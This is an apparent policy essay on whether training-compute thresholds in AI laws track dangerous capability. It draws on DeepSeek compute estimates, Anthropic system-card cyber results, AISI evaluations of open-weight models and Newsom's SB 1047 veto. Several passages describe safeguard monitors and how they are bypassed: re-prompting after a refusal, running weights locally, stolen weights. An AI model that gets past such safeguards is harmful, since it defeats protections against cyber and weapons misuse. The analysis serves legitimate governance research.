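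One of those tests, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), covers hazardous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Ren and colleagues found that models with more general capability and more training compute tended to answer more of the questions correctly. This directly supports using compute as an indicator of danger, but the support is limited. The experts left out the most sensitive facts, so the questions cover only material close to hazardous information, and growing a virus takes much more than passing a virology exam. Since no model crossed 10^26 operations until February 2025, a 2024 study also can't show what happens above the American threshold.

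Specialised biology models fit the pattern less well, and in biology the kind of training data may matter more than the amount of training. Hooker points to xTrimoPGLM, which was trained with six times the 10^23 operations that President Biden's order set as its biological threshold. She judges that it and other models near the threshold did not pose a decidedly different risk from earlier models. Galactica-120B can also work with biological sequences, but they were not the main part of its training data, so the lower biological threshold probably did not apply to it.

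For current models, much of the public evidence comes from the developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, compares Mythos 5.1 with two other recent models on cyberattack tasks. In one test, the models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. In the other, they had to find a flaw in open-source software and begin to exploit it.

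| Model | Working Firefox attacks, out of 250 attempts | Top scores on open-source software | Open-source trials in which the model found a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 17 | 78.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 13 | 80.0% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 4 | 79.4% |

Mythos 5.1 also beats Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's general tests, so in this case greater general ability accompanied greater skill at exploiting flaws, though skill at finding them stayed flat. These figures link dangerous ability to general ability, but they don't by themselves link general ability to training compute.

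A single model can also be more dangerous in one field than in another. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It put the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, though the model was getting closer to the upper one. The testing organisation METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because its research judgement was still below expert level. The same training run produced all three results, so a regulator could not have used its total number of operations to work out which field to worry about.

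### Equal compute, different risk

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable is on general release, while Mythos has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users, limited at first to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way in June.

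In Fable, a detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cyberattacks. A second AI model then helps decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic found that the system responded so consistently in its cyber tests that Fable performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced 245 working Firefox attacks in 250 attempts.

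Hooker had given a similar hypothetical example. Two models trained with equal compute, one with safety training and one without, would count as equally risky under a compute threshold. The Anthropic pair is a stronger example because the weights are identical.

Fable's safeguards don't by themselves justify treating it more leniently in law. Exempting a model because of its safeguards would mean relying on them before anyone outside the company had checked them. Anthropic describes getting past Fable's safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible, and a thief who copied the weights would have the model without them. The European duties to test a model, reduce its risks and protect it against intruders address these problems, so it makes sense to apply them to the underlying model. However, the compute total doesn't help anyone judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

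Risk depends partly on factors outside the model and the company. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of people who want to misuse AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well a society can withstand an attack. The number of users also matters. Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told ABC News that models with a drastically larger impact on society should meet a higher standard than exploratory ones. A model's capability gives some indication of how widely people will use it, but the company's marketing and prices also affect use.

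### The Dutch benefits algorithm

Human-rights advocates make the more basic complaint that computing power has little to do with the harm AI has already done. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch tax agency, which used a simple risk-profiling algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The algorithm needed only modest computing power. It used factors such as dual nationality and income, and it systematically discriminated against minorities and low-income families. The agency pursued people for debts they did not owe, families were torn apart, and some of those wrongly flagged killed themselves.

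No compute threshold would have covered this system. California's act would exclude it even with a threshold of zero, because the act applies only to foundation models. Defenders reply that frontier laws have a different purpose. California's act, for instance, is about catastrophes with mass casualties or enormous damage. Heim and Koessler argue that discrimination depends heavily on how an institution uses a system, so rules for particular uses should address it, whatever the compute. The EU AI Act bans some practices and regulates high-risk uses in separate chapters that do not depend on the 10^25 threshold.

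That reply answers the claim that thresholds failed in the Dutch case. But Van der Geest also worries that a legislature may pass a frontier law and believe it has dealt with AI, while leaving systems like the Dutch one alone. The reply also limits what defenders of thresholds can claim, since it means that compute is supposed to indicate only a narrow class of catastrophic harms. They claim too much if they call models above a threshold "dangerous" or "high-risk" without that qualification.

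### Why governments chose something they could count

The policy writer Dean Ball offered a political explanation for the choice of compute. In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he borrowed the idea of "legibility" from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. Governments cannot manage a complicated world in all its detail, so they impose simple measures on it. France did this after its revolution when it replaced many local units with standard ones such as the kilogram. When generative AI surprised officials in Washington in 2022, they needed a simple way to tell powerful models from the rest, and they could count the operations used to train each one.

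A measure can be easy to count and still be good, as the kilogram is for weight. Ball's stronger objection is that compute is a cost. AI developers would want to use less of it for the same result even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US banking law, instead applies different rules to banks depending on how much capital they hold. That creates problems of its own, but companies generally want to grow.

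This incentive has not stopped leading developers from using more compute. The nearly 5,000-fold rise that Mertens and colleagues recorded happened even as developers became more efficient. A company that halves the compute it needs can use the freed compute to train a better model. Ball's argument applies better to companies that only want to match what others have achieved, although GPT-5 shows that a leading developer may also economise on compute for a time.

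Ball wanted governments to stop using compute to trigger model regulation and to rely instead on existing law, voluntary technical standards and better guidance on testing. He made an exception for reporting requirements at the frontier, which would cover much of what California's act now requires.

Ben Horowitz complained that a model above 10^26 operations might be the one that cures cancer. He also objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do", as ABC News reported. He is right that the number does not separate useful models from harmful ones, but a better measure of capability might not separate them either, because the knowledge behind both uses overlaps. Mythos 5.1 leads on most of the life-science tests that Anthropic reports, including protein design and organic chemistry, and it could also help an amateur make a known weapon. California's act sets no maximum on compute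 and does not prohibit any release. The developer of a cancer-curing model would have to give the state some documents but could still release it.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, gave a more modest defence in the same report. He agreed it was legitimate to criticise the thresholds for not capturing exactly what regulators want to capture, but thought compute was the best measure available.

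### What a developer pays for

Training compute is an incomplete measure even of cost, because the usual estimates cover only the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A later analysis, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that final runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

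Training compute measures more than cost. Mertens and colleagues found that models trained with more compute score higher, even after allowing for release date and developer. Developers pay for compute because it makes models more capable. The claim that compute measures only cost is closer to the truth for two models on either side of a threshold, where a 41-fold spread in efficiency can easily outweigh a tenfold difference in compute.

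There is less evidence that training compute measures danger. Compute correlates with hazardous knowledge in the models that Ren and colleagues tested, but all of those models were below 10^26 operations, and nobody has published a comparable study of models above that level. A regulator who learns that a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train can estimate the cost of the final training run and has good reason to expect a capable model. But the figure would be the same for Fable and Mythos, so it could not show whether one is more dangerous than the other.

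## Small models with dangerous capabilities

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training data, anyone can estimate its training compute and see whether it falls below the legal thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Deciding which capabilities should count as dangerous is harder. The American state laws are mainly about help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control. Tests of mathematics or science are only indirect evidence of such dangers, but they show how close a model trained with modest compute can come to the leading models.

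### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the two figures that the standard formula needs. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and its pre-training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens:

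C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Training DeepSeek-V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The estimate is consistent with the 2.664 million hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800 chips, since each chip would have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is plausible. At $2 per chip-hour, the full training cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of 2024.

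DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3's base model into a reasoning model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them. The training made answers that scored above their group's average more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the average score of R1-Zero, a preliminary version, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students.

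The state laws count reinforcement learning, but it adds almost nothing to R1-Zero's total. The training had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If every answer had reached the maximum length, they would total about 210 billion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes another six, which gives roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, or 2% of pre-training. Very long answers take more computation than this formula counts, but even if the true figure were several times higher, R1-Zero would still be far below 10^25.

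R1 is therefore a clear case of a model near the frontier that both thresholds missed, but weaker evidence that they missed a dangerous one. DeepSeek acknowledged that users could get past R1's safeguards and that better reasoning could make a harmful plan more workable. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, but this falls far short of showing that R1 could help cause mass casualties.

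### Distillation

DeepSeek also trained smaller models to reproduce R1's answers, including the reasoning, which let them skip the trial and error that had produced those answers. Training a model with 33 billion parameters on a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train V3.

Epoch AI has collected scores for small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores show how much a student model can gain.

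| Model | Date | Parameters | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Alibaba's own chat version | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B, distilled from an updated R1 | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | July 2025 | 31 billion, about 3 billion in use | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | October 2024 | Not public | 60% |

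R1 scored 71.5% in DeepSeek's tests, so the distilled 32B model closed more than half the gap between Alibaba's chat version and R1. Seven months after the October update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an 8-billion-parameter model matched that version's score.

A student model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. A model with 33 billion parameters, trained on the same 14.8 trillion tokens as V3, would need 2.9 × 10^24 operations. That is nearly as many as V3 needed, because V3 uses only 37 billion parameters at a time. Qwen3 30B-A3B has few parameters and also took little compute. Even training it on 30 trillion tokens would require only about 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the European threshold.

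The European rule that adds the teacher's compute to the student's would not have put R1's students over the 10^25 threshold. Adding 2.9 × 10^24 for the student to about 3.4 × 10^24 for R1 gives about 6.3 × 10^24. The rule would cover a student of this size only if its teacher had used more compute than R1 did.

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

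By 2026 developers were also using distillation to make large models, as DeepSeek did for its V4 series. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combined their skills in one model through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from how the teachers would have continued them. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a cheaper model from an expensive one, including pruning, which removes less useful parameters, and quantisation, which stores parameters with less precision. Developers can combine these methods, so it may be hard to tell from a model's own training compute where its abilities came from.

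### Compute used after training

A reasoning model can also improve after training by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by answering the same question many times and taking the most common result. R1-Zero's 77.9% was its average for a single attempt. A majority vote among repeated attempts raised the score to 86.7% without changing the model's parameters. The additional attempts use inference compute, which none of the thresholds count.

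Reinforcement learning involves much of the same computation as answering customers, since the model has to write millions of answers, but it counts because those answers are then used to change the parameters. The state laws name reinforcement learning, and it also fits a recital of the AI Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, on methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". So if a developer uses 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the legal total rises by 10^24, but it doesn't change if customers use the same amount on long answers.

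The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how large this gap might be. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggested a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10,000 times the usual inference compute is an increase of four orders of magnitude. With that increase, a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. By the same rule, V3's base model would need about 130 times the usual inference compute to match a model trained with 10^26 operations.

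The result depends heavily on the 0.7. The studies behind it found that a tenfold increase in inference often had the same effect as increasing pre-training compute by between half an order of magnitude and a full one. In Ord's example, the equivalent pre-training compute would then be between 10^26 and 10^28 operations. Ord also notes that many techniques reach a point where more inference doesn't help, though developers were quickly finding ways past it. OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord thought that Deep Research, a product based on o3, might already perform better than a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations.

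Extra inference helps most when someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. This is a concern for cybersecurity, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack worked and try again if it failed. Extra inference is less suited to laboratory biology, where each attempt takes time and materials.

Inference also costs money every time a model is used, which limits what people can do with a small model. Ord reasons that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights must pay for inference too. But an attacker may need only a few successes, and Ord notes that a user could reserve, for example, 100,000 times the normal amount of inference for a handful of important tasks.

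Using more compute at inference helps large models too, so it does not by itself put a small model ahead of a large one that gets the same increase. It does reduce the training needed to reach a given capability. This is a reason to set the threshold lower, but it doesn't show that training compute is the wrong thing to measure.

Counting inference directly would be difficult because, as Ord explains, the thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, and a total that included inference would depend on what each user did with the model. Ord suggests a possible fix, which is to set one threshold at 10^26 for all models and a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. R1 would have been above the lower threshold, but so would many less capable reasoning models, and regulators would have to decide which kinds of training qualified.

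Governments could instead put duties on the companies that run models for customers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The measures work much less well if a company doesn't cooperate, and controls at a cloud provider don't affect a model running on someone's own computer. Ansari still considers training-compute thresholds useful for a first selection, but not enough on their own. Another difficulty is that the training that prepares a model to benefit from more inference can need very little data or compute (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025).

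### Models of DNA and proteins

President Biden's order set its biological threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, without giving a reason. A lower threshold makes sense because a model that learns only from DNA or protein sequences can become good at its one subject with far less computation than a general model, which has to learn languages, facts, programming and much else. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

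Two prominent biology models were trained with at least ten times as much compute as the biological threshold, but far less than the general one. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, generates proteins and took about 10^24 operations to train. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, generates DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the standard formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations. ESM3 appeared while the order was in force, and Evo 2 appeared a month after President Trump revoked it.

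The concern about such models is that a tool for designing useful proteins or genomes could also help someone alter a harmful organism. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. Excluding this data barely changes the number of training operations, so a regulator could not tell from that number whether a developer had done so.

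An amateur learning to work in a laboratory would get much more help from a general model than from a sequence model, which does not teach those skills. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that general models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and helping to troubleshoot experiments. Sequence models are more likely to matter to someone who already has laboratory skills or who also uses a general model.

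No current frontier law would cover Evo 2, partly because it was trained with too little compute. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 operations still wouldn't bring it in, because a model that outputs only DNA is too narrow to meet the states' definition of a foundation model or the European test for a general-purpose one.

It helps to distinguish models trained with little compute from models built for a narrow purpose. R1 is a general model, and a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered it. Covering Evo 2 would take a different definition or a separate rule, such as the one in the Biden order. Heim and Koessler accept that some models with low training compute could pose significant risks, and say that rules outside the general-purpose regime partly address them. But of the frontier rules compared here, only the Biden order set a threshold specifically for biological models, and it is no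 longer in force.

### Open-weight models and cyberattacks

The most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI tested two models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On cyber tasks, they performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

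One set of tests had 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4-Pro.

AISI also used simulated networks to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI thinks its methods slightly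 underestimate the open models, since it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

V4-Pro could be on either side of the European threshold of 10^25 operations. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026) gives it 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, so pre-training took at least 9.4 × 10^24 operations. It would have crossed the threshold at 35 trillion tokens, or if the later training that the AI Act counts added about 6% to the total. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually adds around 1%, but that in one large case it added about 14%.

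AISI gives no training-compute figures, so it is harder to tell which thresholds GLM-5.2 exceeds. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the prices used above, which makes such a run unlikely but still possible, because Z.ai has also raised money from investors. A run of 10^25 would cost about $14 million, which Z.ai could easily afford. Even if GLM-5.2 exceeded the American threshold, Z.ai would probably have too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer.

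| Model | Training compute | European threshold (10^25) | American threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | About 3.3 × 10^24, slightly more for R1 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, a smaller version of V4-Pro | At least 2.5 × 10^24 before later training | Probably below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | At least 9.4 × 10^24 before later training | Too close to call | Below |
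| GLM-5.2 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably below |
| ESM3 | About 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Evo 2 | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

Their low price makes these models more useful to an attacker. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. With V4-Pro, such a run takes at most about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the number used to pre-train the model. An attacker could repeat it a thousand times for about $1,200.

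The models' safeguards hardly hindered AISI. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again. According to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models NIST compared it with. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also bypass its safeguards.

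At least one general model below the American threshold, and perhaps below the European one, has cyber skills close to those of a leading closed model from late 2025. Whether that model, V4-Pro, is dangerous enough for a frontier law to cover depends on how one regards the closed model, Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 deserved scrutiny for its cyber skills, it is hard to explain why V4-Pro should not, given its results on the separate tasks. The best argument for treating V4-Pro differently is its weaker performance on the simulated network.

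### Do dangerous capabilities appear first in large models?

Defenders of thresholds can reply that dangerous general capabilities have so far appeared first in the largest models, so a regulator that watches those models will see each danger before it spreads. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, and the most capable models on its tests have always been closed. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps it has recorded. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match those jumps.

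Other comparisons give similar results. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3, a later open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on cyberattack tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason. If that is right, distillation may transfer a model's general abilities more easily than its rarest and most dangerous ones.

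These studies compare open models with closed ones, however, and provide little evidence about compute. Developers seldom publish training compute for closed models, and GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor. V4-Pro's training compute is close to the European threshold, so it is not a small model by the standards of a few years ago. The evidence supports the claim that well-funded developers of closed models reach a given level of capability first. Their models were probably also the largest in most cases, but this is harder to prove.

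The reply also depends on how the law is meant to use the warning. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, for instance by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. A threshold that alerts a regulator to the first model with a dangerous capability helps with this, even if it misses the models that follow. But four to seven months is a short time to prepare, and the lag was longer in 2025. If the law is meant to ensure that every model with that capability has adequate safeguards, alerting the regulator to the first one is not enough. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

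The reply works well for distillation, because a student model usually needs a capable teacher first. It also holds for extra inference compute if large models receive it too, but a determined user could use far more compute on a small model than most people use on a large one. The reply does not apply to biological models such as ESM3 and Evo 2, which learned from sequence data to do something that large general models had not already done. Watching the largest language models would therefore have given little warning.

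### Do small models descend from models that regulators have checked?

A further defence is that most small but capable models derive from large ones, which have already gone through the checks that a threshold triggers. This is often reasonable when a developer distils its own flagship model into a smaller version, because it has tested the larger model and knows roughly what the smaller one could do.

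DeepSeek's models are a counterexample. R1 was built on V3's base model and then used to train smaller models, and none of these models used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The influence also ran in the other direction, because DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve the finished V3's reasoning. V3 may also have learned indirectly from larger models, since DeepSeek says the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not do this deliberately. Even if OpenAI's models had passed every legal check, nobody would have learned from those checks what V3 could do.

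A parent model's safety record is also a poor guide to the behaviour of models derived from it. Testing the parent can show which dangerous abilities a derived model might acquire, but not whether that model will refuse harmful requests, because another company may have trained it with different aims and anyone with its weights can retrain it. State laws mostly require developers of frontier models to publish documents and report incidents, so a parent above the threshold may not have had any independent safety test.

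In Europe, the Commission could deal with such cases through its power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro's cyber results would be relevant evidence, although a model several months behind the leaders might not count as matching them. California, New York and Illinois have no such power. V4-Pro's pre-training used less than a tenth of the compute threshold in their definition, so their laws would not cover it however well it performed in AISI's tests.

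## Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the law that followed

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. One of his reasons was that small models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Almost everything else changed between the two bills, so comparing them helps show how much the threshold mattered.

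### What SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, argued that the dollar amounts would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). For fine-tuning, the compute test protected them even more. At $2 per chip-hour, reaching its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million, so a company could spend four times the $10 million minimum on fine-tuning without creating a new covered model.

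The bill would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update both compute figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider, among other things, how much compute had been used to train covered models that seemed likely to enable serious harm. But it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. At the prices above, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the compute threshold below that would not have covered any more models. DeepSeek-V3, which cost $5.6 million to train, would have stayed outside the law whatever compute figure the agency chose.

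Under an early draft of the bill, a model could qualify either by passing 10^26 operations in training or because of what people could reasonably expect of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047*. The final text left out the second route.

### What the bill required

The developer of a covered model had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, adopt a written safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, all before training began
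- test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm" before releasing it or putting it to ordinary use, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish the report with redactions
- send the state's Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer
- report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

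Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so it did not cover weights that other people had downloaded.

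The Attorney General could sue for damages or ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a training run that cost $139 million, those maximums were about $14 million and $42 million. The bill also required companies that operate large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off.

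Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that the safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes the safety protocol, but the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks went further, because a court could decide that a developer had followed its own policy and still released a model it should have held back.

### What Newsom objected to

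In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe happened, and accepted that it might have to act without Congress. He said a key question was whether to base regulation on "the cost and number of computations" or on a system's actual risks. The bill combined the two, using cost and computation to select models and then requiring their developers to assess the risks.

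Newsom was largely accurate when he said SB 1047 focused only on the most expensive and large-scale models, since almost all its duties applied only to them. The main exception protected employees of covered developers who warned the authorities about a dangerous model, even if that model was below the threshold.

Newsom therefore warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", but he gave no example. The cyber results of DeepSeek's V4-Pro later partly supported his warning, though V4-Pro is a general model and not especially small. The evidence on specialised biology models is much more limited.

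However, the claim about small models does not by itself justify a veto. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to extend the law to small models or find a trigger that covers both. The veto meant that the bill's duties applied to neither. To justify it, Newsom needed to show that regulating only large models would be worse than regulating none.

He gave two reasons for this view. One was that he feared the bill would hold back innovation that benefits the public. If training compute is a poor guide to danger, some developers of models that pose no danger would have to pay for audits, shutdown systems and lawyers. Heavier duties make each such mistake more expensive. A legislator could reasonably accept a crude threshold for a reporting rule but reject it for a law that lets the state sue over a model's release.

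Newsom's other reason was that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This would be harmful if voters and legislators stopped looking for risks below the threshold because they believed the law had dealt with AI. Van der Geest has a similar worry about frontier laws and systems like the Dutch benefits algorithm. Newsom gave no evidence that SB 1047 would have this effect, and almost any law with a limited scope faces the same objection. A legislature can also reduce the danger by stating what a law leaves out.

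Newsom's fourth complaint was that the bill ignored whether a system operates in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A developer would indeed have had to assess a covered model before using it for something as harmless as summarising emails, because the same model might also help someone attack a power grid. That danger does not depend on whether a hospital or an employer has adopted the model. Rules for high-risk settings address other harms, and California could have had both kinds of law.

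Newsom also said that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. He had a point about the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, since nobody had published a measurement linking it to a particular danger. He did not mention that the bill required a state agency to revise the threshold every year.

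### Replies to the veto

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor's criticisms contradicted each other, summing them up as saying the bill "doesn’t go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms are compatible, because a law can cover too few dangerous models and also impose too much on the ones it covers. Wiener made a stronger point about the result of the veto, which left companies building extremely powerful AI with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked a basis in evidence, and said the governor's office should have raised its concerns while the text could still be amended.

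The statement did not respond directly to the point about smaller models. Wiener had earlier defended 10^26 on the ground that it left out models incapable of critical harm. He and Newsom could both be right, because Wiener was describing the models of 2024 while Newsom was talking about what might emerge later.

Opinions about the bill's scope were divided before the veto. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that it would apply to all large-scale models "regardless of the potential for harm". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said the bill took "a very sensible approach" to balancing AI's promise against its risks.

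Some supporters blamed the veto on lobbying. Teri Olle, whose group, Economic Security California Action, co-sponsored the bill, said its failure showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Technology companies opposed the bill, but her statement contains no evidence that their opposition was decisive. Newsom's motives also would not settle whether the objections to the threshold were sound.

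### The working group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the resulting working group. It published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June.

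The working group sorted possible thresholds into four types and compared each with a rule from another field.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Comparable rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplaces with at most 10 employees are exempt from some injury records | Misses small companies with powerful models; catches big companies only trying out AI |
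| The cost of the model | Training compute | US factories need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Weak guide to risk; needs frequent updates |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Disagreement about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | The EU puts extra duties on online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Measurable only after release, and hard to track for open models |

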